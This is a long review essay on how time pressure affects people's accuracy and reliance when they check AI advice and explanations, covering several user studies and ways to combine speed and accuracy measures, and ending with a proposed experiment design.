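Giving people different time limits for the same material would show how much the limit matters, but no published study seems to have done this for people checking a model's explanations or reasoning. *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026) examines how critical thinking depends on the time available and on when people can use a language model. That question is related, but thinking something through with a model's help is different from checking an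 explanation the model has given.

A study of explanations would need more than two time limits to show where accuracy levels off. If people were more accurate with 90 seconds than with 45, their accuracy might have levelled off after a minute, or it might still be rising at 90 seconds. A third, longer limit would help to distinguish these cases.

*Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (2026) illustrates why the missing comparison matters. People judged whether a language model had answered 15 critical-thinking questions correctly, and the researchers varied the length of the model's answers. The questions come from a test that normally allows 30 minutes for 40 questions, or 45 seconds each. Longer answers also took more time and effort to read, so the researchers couldn't separate the effect of length from the effect of reading time. They suggest measuring or limiting reading time in future studies.

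However, a single limit wouldn't be enough. People might do worse on long answers simply because they couldn't finish them, the same ambiguity as in the 45-second study. With a short and a long limit, researchers could see whether the disadvantage of long answers shrinks when people have time to finish reading.

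## How AI advice keeps accuracy steady when people are hurried

When an AI has already suggested an answer, people who run short of time can submit it instead of guessing. Their accuracy then depends partly on how good the AI is. The speed-accuracy trade-off curve starts at the AI's accuracy rather than at chance, so hurrying lowers people's accuracy less than it would without the AI.

Swaroop and colleagues had participants prescribe medicines to aliens under time limits they could exceed. In the second experiment, people who saw AI advice with each question worked almost twice as fast under time pressure and lost little accuracy. They also accepted much more of the AI's bad advice, but this hardly affected their average score.

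### Prescribing with an AI adviser

The study reused the aliens from the decision-set follow-up but gave participants a harder task. Participants read an alien's rules and observed symptoms, then chose one medicine. Some rules led to an intermediate symptom, such as low blood pressure, that other rules then used, much like an explicit cognitive chunk. Each alien had two acceptable medicines. Participants earned 1 point for choosing the one that addressed more of the observed symptoms, 0.5 for the other and nothing for any other medicine. Accuracy in this study is the average number of points, not the share of correct answers.

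The AI recommended the best medicine 60 percent of the time, the second-best 20 percent and a wrong one 20 percent. The second-best medicine earned half credit, so someone who always copied the AI would score 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.70. The AI also gave an intermediate symptom that led to the medicine as its reason. The researchers made the first two recommendations correct for everyone, because people tend to distrust an AI that starts badly.

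One group worked without advice. A second group saw the advice together with the question, and a third answered first, then saw the advice and could change their answer. The remaining participants got a random mix of these arrangements. Hurried participants who saw the advice after answering got 20 seconds to reconsider, on top of the usual 60.

In the second experiment, each person worked for 20 minutes, either with the timers or without them. After exclusions, 316 people remained.

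| | Accuracy without timers | Accuracy with timers | Seconds without timers | Seconds with timers | Overreliance without timers | Overreliance with timers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 0.66 | 0.51 | 86 | 44 | | |
| Advice with the question | 0.77 | 0.74 | 76 | 41 | 0.41 | 0.59 |
| Advice after a first answer | 0.79 | 0.76 | 79 | 55 | 0.36 | 0.44 |
| Random mix | 0.73 | 0.73 | 76 | 54 | 0.50 | 0.44 |

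When hurried, people without advice roughly halved their time, and their accuracy fell by 0.15. People who saw the advice with the question saved almost as much time, but their accuracy fell by only 0.03. Their overreliance, the share of wrong or second-best recommendations they followed, rose from 41 to 59 percent.

The evidence that advice protects accuracy is weaker than it looks from the averages, because only about 40 people worked without advice. Based on the published standard errors, the 95 percent interval for the accuracy they lost when hurried runs from about 0.02 to 0.28. People with advice lost 0.12 less, but the interval for that difference runs from about −0.02 to 0.26. Advice probably does reduce the loss, since copying the AI guarantees an average accuracy of 0.70, but the size of the effect is very uncertain.

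People with timers also hurried more than they had to, averaging 41 seconds when the suggested time was 60. The people without timers were under some pressure too, because the researchers had asked everyone to treat as many aliens as possible before the session ended. A comparison with people who had no reason to hurry might have shown larger effects.

### What the average hides

The score hardly changed because bad advice was in the minority and half of it still earned half marks.

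The AI's advice was flawed on 40 percent of questions. Accepting flawed advice loses 0.5 points if the medicine is second-best and 1 point if it is wrong, compared with finding the best medicine. If people accept both kinds equally often, the average loss is 0.75 points. With 41 percent overreliance, the highest possible score on these questions is 1 − 0.41 × 0.75 = 0.69. With 59 percent, it is 0.56. That is a large drop, but it applies to only four questions in ten, so its effect on the overall score is at most

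0.18 × 0.40 × 0.75 ≈ 0.05.

The real loss in accuracy was probably smaller. The calculation assumes that people who rejected the advice would have found the best medicine, and people without advice scored only 0.51 to 0.66. Hurried people may also have accepted more of the good advice, which would make up for some of the loss. But if all the extra advice they accepted was for wrong medicines, the loss could reach 0.07.

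That last case is unlikely, because second-best medicines are easier to accept by mistake. Someone can follow the rules and confirm that the recommended medicine is allowed without looking for a better one. Swaroop and colleagues included these medicines partly for that reason. They don't report overreliance separately for the two kinds of flawed advice, so the 59 percent could come from people who accepted every second-best medicine but only 18 percent of the wrong ones, or from people who accepted 59 percent of both. The first group would still be checking most of the advice, though not very thoroughly.

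Relying more on AI advice does more harm when more of the advice is flawed and when each error is more serious. In the next table, the rise in overreliance stays at 18 points, while the share of flawed advice and the damage per error change. In the last column, a wrong medicine harms the alien and loses 5 points instead of 1.

| Share of advice that is flawed | Half of it earns half marks | All of it is wrong | All of it is wrong and harmful |
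|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| 20% | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.18 |
| 40% | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.36 |
| 60% | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.54 |

In practice, overreliance would probably not rise by 18 points in every row. People may trust an AI less if they notice it is often wrong, and they may hardly check a very good one. The more accurate the AI is, the harder it is to tell from average accuracy whether people are checking its advice. Suppose an AI is wrong on 5 percent of questions, and hurried people go from accepting 41 percent of its errors to accepting all of them. Average accuracy then falls by at most 0.03, even though people no longer catch any of the errors.

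People also make more errors in total when they get through more work. In 20 minutes, someone who takes 76 seconds per alien treats about 16, and someone who takes 41 seconds treats about 29. At the measured rates, the slower person accepts two or three flawed recommendations per session and the faster person accepts about seven. The faster person also treats many more aliens correctly, so whether the extra speed is worthwhile depends on how bad the errors are. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* raises the same concern about aviation, health care and nuclear energy, where average performance can improve while rare, severe failures go unnoticed.

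Average accuracy can stay flat while people's reliance on AI changes, even when nobody is in a hurry. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people followed an AI's predictions more often when the predictions came with explanations. Much of the increase was on wrong predictions, and average accuracy did not meaningfully change.

### When the same people work with and without timers

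The first experiment by Swaroop and colleagues had a less clear result. The 159 people in the analysis each worked four five-minute shifts, alternating between timers and no timers. Without advice, people's accuracy was 0.58 without timers and 0.59 with them, although their average time fell from 63 to 41 seconds. For people who saw advice with the question, accuracy went from 0.74 without timers to 0.72 with them, and overreliance rose from 0.51 to 0.56, though that rise was not significant.

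A plausible reason for the difference is that people kept working quickly after they had been timed. People whose first shift had no timers took their time in that shift, but by their next untimed shift they had worked with timers once, and they kept up the faster pace. People who started with timers had already been hurried before their first untimed shift. The "no timers" average therefore includes a lot of hurried work, which makes the two conditions look more alike than they otherwise would.

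Overreliance also seemed to carry over between shifts. People's overreliance in the first shift predicted their overreliance in the other three if the first shift had timers, but not if it had none, though only 41 people were in that comparison. Staff who are hurried during busy periods might go on checking less carefully when things calm down, but five-minute shifts are weak evidence for that.

Carry-over can't explain everything, because people without advice still took 22 seconds longer when the timers were off, and their accuracy didn't improve. This group had only about 20 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate gain. Still, the fall in unaided accuracy from 0.66 to 0.51 appeared in only one of the two experiments.

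The mixed group is an exception to flat accuracy with advice. In the first experiment, its accuracy fell from 0.70 to 0.65 under time pressure, significantly below that of the other groups with advice. People in this group had no advice on about a third of their questions, so part of the fall may have come from having nothing to copy. In the second experiment, the group's accuracy didn't fall.

### Pathologists with ten seconds per image

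In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) studied 28 pathology experts who were hurried at a task from their own job, estimating the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images. Most had over 15 years of experience. They judged 20 images alone and then, at least two weeks later, judged the same images with an AI's estimate on the screen. The AI was a real system that was very accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

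Half of the images in each round came with a ten-second countdown. The software blurred the image when three quarters of the time had passed, but participants could still answer after the countdown ended.

| | No countdown | Countdown |
|---|---|---|
| Average error alone, percentage points | 13.55 | 15.29 |
| Average error with AI, percentage points | 11.74 | 12.23 |
| Reliance on the AI | 0.48 | 0.54 |

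Reliance here measures how far people moved from their own earlier estimate towards the AI's. If a pathologist first said 40 percent, the AI said 60 percent and the final answer was 50 percent, reliance was 0.5. Reliance rose significantly under the countdown. The countdown added 1.7 points to the error without AI and 0.5 points with it, a pattern like the alien results but milder. The difference between those two increases could easily be due to chance (p = 0.46), so the experiment doesn't show that the AI protected accuracy from the countdown. The evidence that the AI reduced errors overall is clearer.

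Rosbach and colleagues also counted how often the AI's advice led an expert to abandon a correct judgment. A judgment was correct if it rightly placed the sample above or below 25 percent tumour cells, the minimum for a common method of DNA sequencing. Experts abandoned correct judgments in 38 of 560 cases, or about 7 percent. Half of these reversals (19) happened under the countdown, so hurrying did not make them more frequent.

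The countdown may have made these errors larger. The average error in such cases was 19 points without the countdown and 28 with it, which the researchers interpret as more severe automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output uncritically. But there were 19 such cases with the countdown and 19 without it, and the errors varied widely, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

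Experts followed the AI to a correct judgment in 29 cases and to a wrong one in 38. The AI lowered the average error, but these switches made more judgments wrong than right at the threshold that matters for sequencing. The more useful measure depends on what the doctor needs the estimate for.

*When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues, 2024) examined confirmation bias in another analysis with the 28 experts. The researchers expected experts to follow bad advice more readily when it resembled their own earlier mistake, and the experts did. When the AI's estimate was close to the expert's first one, the AI's estimate had a weight of 0.60 in the final answer and the expert's own had a weight of 0.25. When the two were far apart, the weights were 0.43 and 0.47. The researchers also expected time pressure to strengthen this bias, but it seemed to weaken it.

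Hurried experts were less biased towards advice they already agreed with, but this may be the same change as the rise in reliance. In the 2026 analysis, the AI's weight was 0.41 without the countdown and 0.48 with it. Suppose an expert's first estimate is 20 points from the AI's. With a weight of 0.41, the final answer ends up about 12 points from the AI's, and with 0.48, about 10 points. The gap between the first estimate and the advice affects the final answer less because the expert gives the AI more weight whatever it recommends. Hurried experts may have shown less bias because they were less attached to their own opinions.

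### When less time means less reliance

Hurrying people doesn't always make them follow an AI more. In *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023) separated two periods that most studies shorten together: the time people had to look at a problem before giving a first answer, and the time they had to consider the AI's suggestion afterwards. The tasks were spatial reasoning and estimating quantities.

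People were more likely to follow the AI when they had longer to consider its suggestion. The effect of giving them less time before they saw the suggestion depended on the task. Participants also tended to stick to their first answers.

This fits the alien study if hurried people fall back on whichever answer takes the least effort. It is easiest to copy the advice when it comes with the question, but once people have committed to an answer, it is easier to keep it because changing it takes time. Timers raised overreliance by 18 points when the advice came with the question but only 8 points when it came after a first answer. Those timers cut the time both before and after the advice appeared, so some people may have given careless first answers and then needed the AI more.

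Hurry can also make people worse at both accepting correct advice and rejecting wrong advice. In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Haduong and Smith (2024) asked 302 people whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Participants answered, saw an AI's verdict and could then change their answers. In one condition, they earned a 50-cent bonus only for a correct answer within 30 seconds. Participants in that condition took about 20 seconds per review, compared with 30 in the other conditions, and were slightly less accurate.

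Some participants also saw a written explanation from ChatGPT for the AI's verdict. Under time pressure, these people were significantly less likely to correct a mistake when the AI was right, and significantly less likely to keep a correct answer when the AI was wrong. If they had simply relied on the AI more, or less, these two measures would have moved in opposite directions. Copying the AI would also have been no better than guessing, because the researchers had picked reviews so that it was right only half the time.

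### One hour or four for a coding task

Ten seconds or a minute per question is much less time than most work takes. In *Offloading Score*, Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) gave 40 freelance developers either one hour or four hours to build a web application, using any AI tools they liked.

Someone who asks an AI to write a whole program isn't accepting or rejecting a single answer, so the researchers measured reliance differently. They recorded each developer's screen and actions, divided the work into steps and had a language model estimate how many steps the job would have taken without AI. The offloading score is the share of those estimated steps that the developer saved. If someone took 150 steps on a job estimated to take 273 without AI, the score would be (273 − 150)/273, or 0.45.

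| | One hour | Four hours |
|---|---|---|
| Offloading score | 0.451 | 0.308 |
| AI output reused with little or no change | 25.6% | 11.9% |
| AI output rejected | 15.6% | 22.8% |
| Requests for the AI to carry out a subtask | 38.5% | 29.6% |
| Requests for help with planning | 33.3% | 39.8% |

The difference in offloading score was significant (p = 0.018). Developers with less time handed more of the work to the AI and used more of its output unchanged. However, the researchers designed the experiment to test their measure, and they assumed that time pressure increases reliance. If the scores had been equal, they would have doubted the measure rather than the assumption. The AI's share of the code was also higher under the shorter deadline, at 15 percent compared with 5, but that difference was not quite significant.

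The study compares how developers worked but not how well their applications functioned, so it can't show whether accuracy stayed flat. It includes a test of how well developers understood their own programs. Across all 40 developers, those who offloaded more scored slightly lower, but the correlation was only −0.145, which could be due to chance in such a small sample.

The correlation became −0.44 when the researchers left out about 30 percent of the developers, a cluster who had relied heavily on AI and still understood their code well. Leaving out people who don't fit a trend strengthens almost any trend, so the larger figure deserves little weight. Several developers in the cluster had used the AI for features they didn't know how to build, and one described planning back and forth with it. They may have used the AI partly to learn, which could explain why relying on it didn't reduce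 their understanding much.

### Is it sensible to rely more when time is short?

If someone has 40 seconds and a good adviser, following the advice may be the best use of the time. On the alien task, copying every recommendation would have raised hurried people's score from 0.51, which is what they got without advice, to 0.70. Calling all of this copying "overreliance" seems unfair, because the word covers only the cases in which the advice was flawed. A person who can't tell in time which advice is flawed has to accept some of it to benefit from the rest.

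*Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* describes earlier research in which people with plenty of time tended to ignore a highly reliable automated detection aid and did worse than the aid would have done alone. Under time pressure, they followed it and did at least as well as the aid alone. In the paper's own study, hurrying helped only when the target was hard to find, presumably because people gain little from deferring to a machine when they can easily see the answer themselves.

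AI advice may raise average accuracy even when it is wrong more often than right. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave people reasoning problems with tempting wrong answers and let them consult an AI that the researchers had secretly made right or wrong. In the first of three experiments, accuracy was 25 percentage points higher than without AI when the AI was right and 15 points lower when it was wrong. At those rates, people gain on average as long as the AI is right more than 15/(15 + 25), or 37.5 percent, of the time.

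Shaw and Nave use "cognitive surrender" to mean adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They consider this "not inherently irrational" if the system is statistically better than the person, according to *Research finds AI users scarily willing to surrender their cognition to LLMs* (2026), a news report on their study. In their experiment with time pressure, people lost less accuracy by hurrying when the AI was correct, but a faulty AI lowered accuracy whether or not they hurried.

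*Stuck on Suggestions* also cautions against treating all reliance on AI as a bias. More experienced pathologists relied on the AI less, which protected them from its mistakes but may also have led them to disregard some good advice.

The main objection is that the person is often there to check the AI. Hospitals and regulators want a human to make the final decision so that someone will catch the system's errors. Someone who copies every recommendation catches none of them, and the AI could do the job faster alone. In the alien study, people who saw the advice with the question rejected 59 percent of the flawed recommendations without timers and 41 percent with them. They caught about 30 percent fewer errors under time pressure, even though their average score barely changed.

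Relying more on the AI is also sensible only if people have reason to think it is good. Participants in the alien study had little way of knowing that the AI scored 0.70, because they got no feedback on their answers after the practice questions and its first two recommendations were always right. If it had scored 0.40, the hurried participants would have done worse by copying it than by working alone, but they might have copied it anyway.

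A sensible person in a hurry would also be selective, accepting advice quickly when it is probably right and spending the saved time on doubtful cases. To see whether people do this, researchers need to report how often participants accept good advice as well as how often they accept bad advice. Swaroop and colleagues report only the second figure, but the hotel review study reports both, and its hurried participants became less selective when they saw written explanations. The two sides of this debate are partly arguing about different things, because relying more on advice can raise average accuracy and still leave people worse at telling good advice from bad.

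Some people stay selective about AI advice under time pressure. Swaroop and colleagues split the participants who had advice into two halves by how much they overrelied on it. Even with timers, the half that overrelied less scored higher than both the AI alone and people without advice. The other half beat the people without advice but not the AI. This comparison is partly circular, because accepting bad advice less often tends to raise the score. But the pattern also held when the researchers sorted people by their overreliance in the first ten minutes and compared their scores in the last ten.

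Showing the advice later may help people who overrely on it. Among the hurried participants in the mixed group, those who overrelied more got about 55 percent of hard questions right when the advice came with the question, and about 70 percent when they had to answer before seeing it, though answering first also took them longer. The others did about equally well either way, so making them answer first would mostly have slowed them down. These comparisons are exploratory and involve few people, but they suggest that a system could save time on easy questions and still slow down the people most likely to copy its advice on hard ones.

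## Measuring speed and accuracy together

An explanation can make people slower, less accurate or both, so a researcher comparing how easy two explanations are to use has to consider both speed and accuracy. The simplest way to avoid considering both is to assume that accuracy stays about the same and compare only the times.

### A score based on time alone

Lage, Ross and colleagues (2018), in *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior*, took this approach to find models that people can follow easily. (Several of them also worked on the decision-set studies.) People simulated a model on various inputs, and the researchers gave the model a score for each input:

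score = cap − mean response time

If the mean response time is above the cap, the score is zero. The cap has to be long enough to include every genuine attempt. A model's overall score is the average of its scores over a sample of inputs.

They used the score to choose between models that already predicted well. One task was to tell edible mushrooms from poisonous ones, and another was to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. For each, they trained 500 decision trees, which are flowcharts of simple tests, and considered only trees above a minimum predictive accuracy. Because testing every tree on people would have taken far too long, they used a statistical model to estimate the response time for each untested tree from its similarity to the tested ones. People next tried the tree with the lowest plausible time (the estimate minus one standard deviation). The search ran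 for ten rounds, with seven or nine machine learning researchers answering eight questions in each. Response times fell, but with so few people the differences were not statistically significant.

The score doesn't include people's accuracy, so careless answers can raise it. With a cap of 60 seconds, a model that people study for 40 seconds scores 20, while one they give up on after 2 seconds scores 58, even if all their answers are guesses. Accuracy was always above 85 percent here, so nothing that extreme happened.

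But a minimum of 85 percent still lets accuracy vary. On the two invented trade-off curves from the start, people need about 43 seconds to reach 94 percent on the easier explanation and about 35 seconds to reach 85 percent on the harder one. If they were that much less careful with the harder explanation, it would score 25 and the easier one 17, so the search would wrongly pick the harder one. Using the same people for every model made this less likely, since each person probably stayed about equally careful.

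The choice between mean and median time can also change which model appears faster. In a pilot on Mechanical Turk, Lage and colleagues tested one model with 33 people and another with 24. The first model had the longer mean time (31.6 seconds against 30.9) but the shorter median (26.9 against 30.3). Both differences were well within the margin of error.

### Three combined scores

Psychologists have long tried to merge time and accuracy into a single number. Stafford (2020), in *Quantifying the benefits of using decision models*, gives the usual reason: both measures depend on how people choose to trade speed for accuracy, so neither can be read directly as ability. Three of the best-known scores are:

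- Inverse efficiency = mean time for correct answers ÷ share of answers that are correct. Lower is better.
- Correct answers per minute = number of correct answers ÷ total minutes spent. Higher is better.
- Balanced integration score = z(accuracy) − z(time). Higher is better. Here z is the number of standard deviations above the average of everything in the comparison.

The next table applies them to four invented explanations, assuming that wrong answers take as long as right ones.

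| Explanation | Time | Accuracy | Inverse efficiency | Correct per minute | Balanced score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 seconds | 75% | 40 seconds | 1.50 | −0.03 |
| B | 45 seconds | 95% | 47 seconds | 1.27 | 1.76 |
| C | 60 seconds | 90% | 67 seconds | 0.90 | 0.39 |
| D | 85 seconds | 80% | 106 seconds | 0.56 | −2.11 |

Explanation A ranks first on inverse efficiency and on correct answers per minute, but B ranks first on the balanced score. The first two scores give the same ranking because, under the assumption about wrong answers, one is the reciprocal of the other.

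Inverse efficiency is the average time per correct answer, so a wrong answer counts only as lost time. That may be fair when mistakes are harmless, as in a crossword, but not when they can hurt someone, as with a prescription. The measure also doesn't correct for guessing. Someone who answers yes-or-no questions at random after 2 seconds has an inverse efficiency of 4 seconds, or 15 correct answers per minute, which is much better than people did with any of the four explanations. If we add this person to the table as a fifth row, the balanced score ranks them fourth, ahead of D.

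In *Combining Speed and Accuracy in Cognitive Psychology*, Bruyer and Brysbaert (2011) advise against relying on inverse efficiency, though they had hoped to recommend it. They tested it on data from 975 people who had decided whether strings of letters were real French words. People recognise common words faster and more accurately than rare ones, so a good score should clearly reflect word frequency. But word frequency explained 33 percent of the variation in response times and only 12 percent of the variation in inverse efficiency, because dividing by accuracy added a lot of noise. The two measures did equally well only for words that people got right at least 90 percent of the time, and they suggest not using inverse efficiency when accuracy is lower than that.

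In the decision-set follow-up, only three of the 18 estimated average accuracies are above 90 percent. Noise would also be a serious problem, because each person answered six questions of each type in most of the follow-up's experiments. A single mistake raises inverse efficiency by 20 percent, for example from 40 seconds to 48, which is about as much as eight extra lines added to the response time.

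### Is the balanced score better?

Liesefeld and Janczyk (2018), in *Combining speed and accuracy to control for speed-accuracy trade-offs(?)*, tested the combined scores on simulated people whose true ability they knew. They used the diffusion model to simulate two groups with the same drift, which made the groups equally able. They then set a lower boundary for one group, which made it hastier. A combined score would ideally rate the two groups the same.

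In an example with five simulated people from each group, the hasty ones averaged 353 milliseconds and 71 percent accuracy, and the careful ones averaged 624 milliseconds and 98 percent. The hasty group looked better on inverse efficiency (496 milliseconds against 638) and on correct answers per second (2.02 against 1.57). Both groups got 0.00 on the balanced score.

This tie is weak evidence that the two groups performed equally well. When two groups are far apart and the people within each are similar, one group is about one standard deviation above the average and the other about one below, however large the difference between them. The faster group therefore gains about a point for speed and loses about a point for accuracy. The scores would still have been about zero if the careful group had taken twice as long. For the same reason, A and B would both score exactly zero if we compared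 only their averages.

Better evidence comes from a simulation in which people differed from one another. In *Same same but different*, Liesefeld and Janczyk (2022) simulated people working under two conditions and made each person slightly more cautious in one of them. Of 1,000 such experiments, 85 percent showed a significant difference in time and 80 percent in accuracy, but only 7 percent showed one in the balanced score, close to the 5 percent expected by chance.

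Vandierendonck (2021), in *On the Utility of Integrated Speed-Accuracy Measures*, found that in most of his simulations every combined score changed with people's caution, including the balanced one. Liesefeld and Janczyk attribute this result to mistakes in his simulations and analyses. Vandierendonck also found that the problem matters less if each person sees all the conditions in random order, because their caution is then spread evenly over the conditions. The decision-set teams randomised the order, but their participants could see at a glance that an explanation was long and become more careful with it.

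A bigger drawback for people who design explanations is that the balanced score depends on the other explanations in the comparison. Suppose explanation D had taken 50 seconds and produced 50 percent accuracy. A would then score 1.36 and B 1.12, so A would overtake B although neither had changed. D's low accuracy widens the spread of accuracies, which makes B's advantage look smaller.

No formula can determine how much a mistake matters, so it seems better to ask the people it would affect. If avoiding one error is worth k seconds of someone's time, the effective time per question is the response time plus k times the error rate. This is 30 + 0.25k seconds for A and 45 + 0.05k for B. The two are equal when k is 75, so B is better if preventing a mistake is worth more than 75 seconds, as it surely is when the mistake could poison a patient. Readers can do this calculation themselves as long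 as researchers publish both the times and the accuracies.

### Why self-chosen time is hard to interpret

Combined scores summarise how people performed at the speed they chose, not how they would have performed with more or less time. Comparing quick answers with slow ones in the same data may not show this either. Heitz traces that method back to 1911, when the psychologist Henmon asked people which of two lines was longer and sorted their answers by response time. According to *Decoupling speed and accuracy in an urgent decision-making task*, Wickelgren called the trade-off found by sorting answers afterwards the "micro-trade-off" and the one found by imposing different speeds the "macro-trade-off".

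Slow answers can be less accurate than quick ones even when extra time improves accuracy, because people spend more time on hard questions. Suppose people spend 20 seconds on each easy question and get 90 percent right. They spend 60 seconds on each hard question and get 75 percent right, but would have got only 60 percent right if they had stopped at 20 seconds. The extra time raised their accuracy on hard questions by 15 percentage points, but their slow answers are still 15 points less accurate than their quick ones.

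Comparing slow people with fast people has a similar problem. One person may be slow because they check every rule twice, and another because they are lost. Careful people raise the slow group's average accuracy and confused people lower it, so the result depends on how many of each take part. In *Speed–Accuracy Trade-Off?*, Domingue, Kanopka and colleagues (2022) looked at 29 data sets from cognitive tasks and found no consistent relationship between accuracy and small differences in self-chosen speed.

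In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025), for example, 283 people looked at data on university students, including grades and family background, and predicted whether each student would graduate or drop out. They made a first choice, saw an AI's suggestion (for most people, with an explanation) and then made a final choice. They had no time limit.

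| Time taken for the choice | First choice correct | Final choice correct |
|---|---|---|
| Under 2 seconds | 65.4% | 75.1% |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 66.8% | 73.3% |
| 5 to 20 seconds | 63.4% | 72.7% |
| Over 20 seconds | 64.6% | 66.8% |

First choices were about equally accurate however long people took. This result fits two explanations. Time may not have mattered because people learn most of what they can from a glance at the grades. Or people may have spent longer on the students they found hard to judge, and the extra time may have only made up for the difficulty.

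Final choices were less accurate when people took longer, but thinking about the AI's suggestion may not have caused the drop. People decided about 46 percent faster when the AI agreed with their first choice, so the slow answers must include many disagreements. The AI was right 73 percent of the time, and people's first choices were right 65.5 percent of the time. If the AI's errors and people's errors were unrelated, both would be right 84 percent of the time when they agreed. When they disagreed, the AI would be right only 59 percent of the time, so even someone who always followed it would do much worse on those questions than on the ones where they agreed.

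In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) trained AI agents to play the video game Ms. Pacman, each with one of four goals, such as eating dots or losing a life quickly. One hundred people saw explanations of an agent's decisions and had to pick its goal, so guessing would score 25 percent. They compared people as well as individual answers, and people who spent more time in total were somewhat more accurate (a correlation of 0.325).

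Towers and colleagues call this correlation weak and write that people who thought longer were not significantly more accurate. But with 100 people, it is significant (p is about 0.001), with a 95 percent interval from about 0.14 to 0.49. It still doesn't show that more time would help, because people who take longer may also be more motivated or know the game better.

The times for individual answers fit this doubt. For three of the four types of explanation, right and wrong answers took about equally long. For the fourth, a written description of the agent's next action, right answers took longer (p = 0.029), but this difference would not be significant after correcting for four tests. With two of the explanations, people did little better than guessing, at 22.5 and 28.7 percent. People have little to gain from studying an explanation for longer if it contains little that helps with the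 question.

The result is much clearer when researchers control how much time people have. In *Global gain modulation generates time-dependent urgency during perceptual choice in humans*, 21 people judged the direction of moving dots, with the difficulty fixed for each person. Without a deadline, they were 86.8 percent accurate and typically took 1.19 seconds. With a heavy penalty for taking more than 1.4 seconds, they were 77.8 percent accurate and typically took 0.70 seconds. The same people did the same task in both conditions, so the loss of 9 percentage points must come from the deadline.

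### When an explanation improves both measures

These difficulties don't arise when people are both faster and more accurate with one explanation than with another. A trade-off between speed and accuracy can't produce that result, and every reasonable combined score ranks that explanation higher.

*Honest Students from Untrusted Teachers* (Eisenstein, Andor and colleagues, 2022) found this with highlighted passages. Its system answers questions about a text and highlights the part it used. One version also adds notes in brackets to make the highlighted part clear on its own, such as "[Astarte]" after "the grieving goddess". People saw a question, the passage and the system's answer, and judged whether the answer was correct. Half of the 470 answers were correct.

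People without highlighting took a median of 322 seconds to judge five answers. Highlighting saved about 21 seconds, and highlighting with notes saved about 36. Eisenstein and colleagues report that both also made people significantly more accurate, with log-odds gains of 0.24 for highlighting and 0.16 for highlighting with notes. If people were right 80 percent of the time without help, these gains would raise their accuracy to about 84 and 82 percent.

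This is probably because highlighting reduces the work of checking. Someone checking an answer first has to find the relevant sentence, and each line they no longer need to search saves time and removes a chance to overlook something. Extra chunks in a decision set add work, which takes time and creates more chances to overlook something.

The benefit may be smaller in everyday use. Eisenstein and colleagues included only questions for which the system gave the same answer whether or not it was restricted to the highlighted part. This probably excluded many cases in which the system highlighted the wrong sentence, which might slow people down or mislead them.

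Choosing between the two kinds of highlighting again means weighing speed against accuracy. People were 15 seconds faster with the notes but slightly less accurate, though either difference could be due to chance (p ≈ 0.13 for both).

### An experiment to trace the whole curve

To learn how more time would affect accuracy, researchers have to set the response times themselves. *Bayesian adaptive model estimation to solve the speed accuracy tradeoff problem* points out that people without a time limit tend to answer only once they feel confident, so the data show almost nothing about how accurate they would have been earlier. The study with a 45-second limit doesn't show how people would have done with more time.

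Speed and accuracy have already been measured together in a task with moving dots. *Between-subjects speed-accuracy trade-off for a random dot motion task* assigned 400 people to eleven groups with different deadlines, most averaging between 200 and 2,500 milliseconds. Accuracy rose with the deadline, by different amounts for easy and hard displays.

A similar experiment with decision sets could use explanations with one, three and five cognitive chunks, because chunks had the largest effect on time and an uncertain effect on accuracy. Researchers would randomly assign each person a single time limit of 10, 20, 40, 80 or 120 seconds per question, which avoids the carry-over that blurred the results of the first alien experiment. Everyone would answer 18 verification questions, six at each level of complexity. The chance level is known for yes-or-no questions, so each curve has only three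 unknown numbers. Five time limits are enough to estimate these and to check roughly whether the curve has the expected shape.

A response signal would work better than an ordinary deadline, because with a deadline many people would finish early to be safe, as the people watching dots did when they answered in half the time allowed. Using deadlines for some groups and instructions to hurry for others would be a mistake, because Katsimpokis, Hawkins and van Maanen (2020) found in *Not all Speed-Accuracy Trade-Off Manipulations Have the Same Psychological Effect* that the two produce different trade-off curves.

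Timing should start when the explanation appears. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, the text appeared word by word and timing started only once it was complete, so the response times left out much of the time people spent reading. People were still slowest with the most persuasive explanations, but the true difference in response time between those explanations and no explanation was probably larger than measured.

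The number of participants needed depends on what the researchers want to detect. They may want to know whether accuracy differs between one chunk and five at a particular time limit. To test the prediction that time limits turn slowness into errors, they must also check whether that difference changes from one limit to another, which takes twice as many people. The table assumes an average accuracy of 80 percent, independent answers, and an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 0.05 significance threshold.

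| Difference to detect | People needed, gap at one limit | People needed, change in the gap between two limits |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 210 | 420 |
| 5 points | 840 | 1,675 |

Detecting a 5-point gap at one time limit takes about 1,000 answers for each combination of complexity and time limit, by the same calculation as for the decision-set follow-up. At six answers per person, this requires 168 people for each limit, or 840 for all five.

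The largest of these samples would provide about 30,000 answers, comparable to the roughly 25,000 judgements Eisenstein and colleagues collected for their highlighting study. If 25 to 59 percent of participants failed the practice questions, as in the two decision-set studies, the researchers would have to recruit 2,200 to 4,100 people to get 1,675. At an average of $3 each, this would cost roughly $7,000 to $12,000 plus the recruitment website's fees.

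More participants won't help much if the study uses only a few decision sets. Suppose that accuracy varies among sets with the same number of chunks, with a standard deviation of 10 points. With one set per chunk count, the difference in accuracy between two chunk counts would have a standard error of 14 points, however many people took part. With 200 sets per chunk count, the standard error would be 1 point. A computer can easily generate that many sets, and each person would see only 18 of them, chosen at random.
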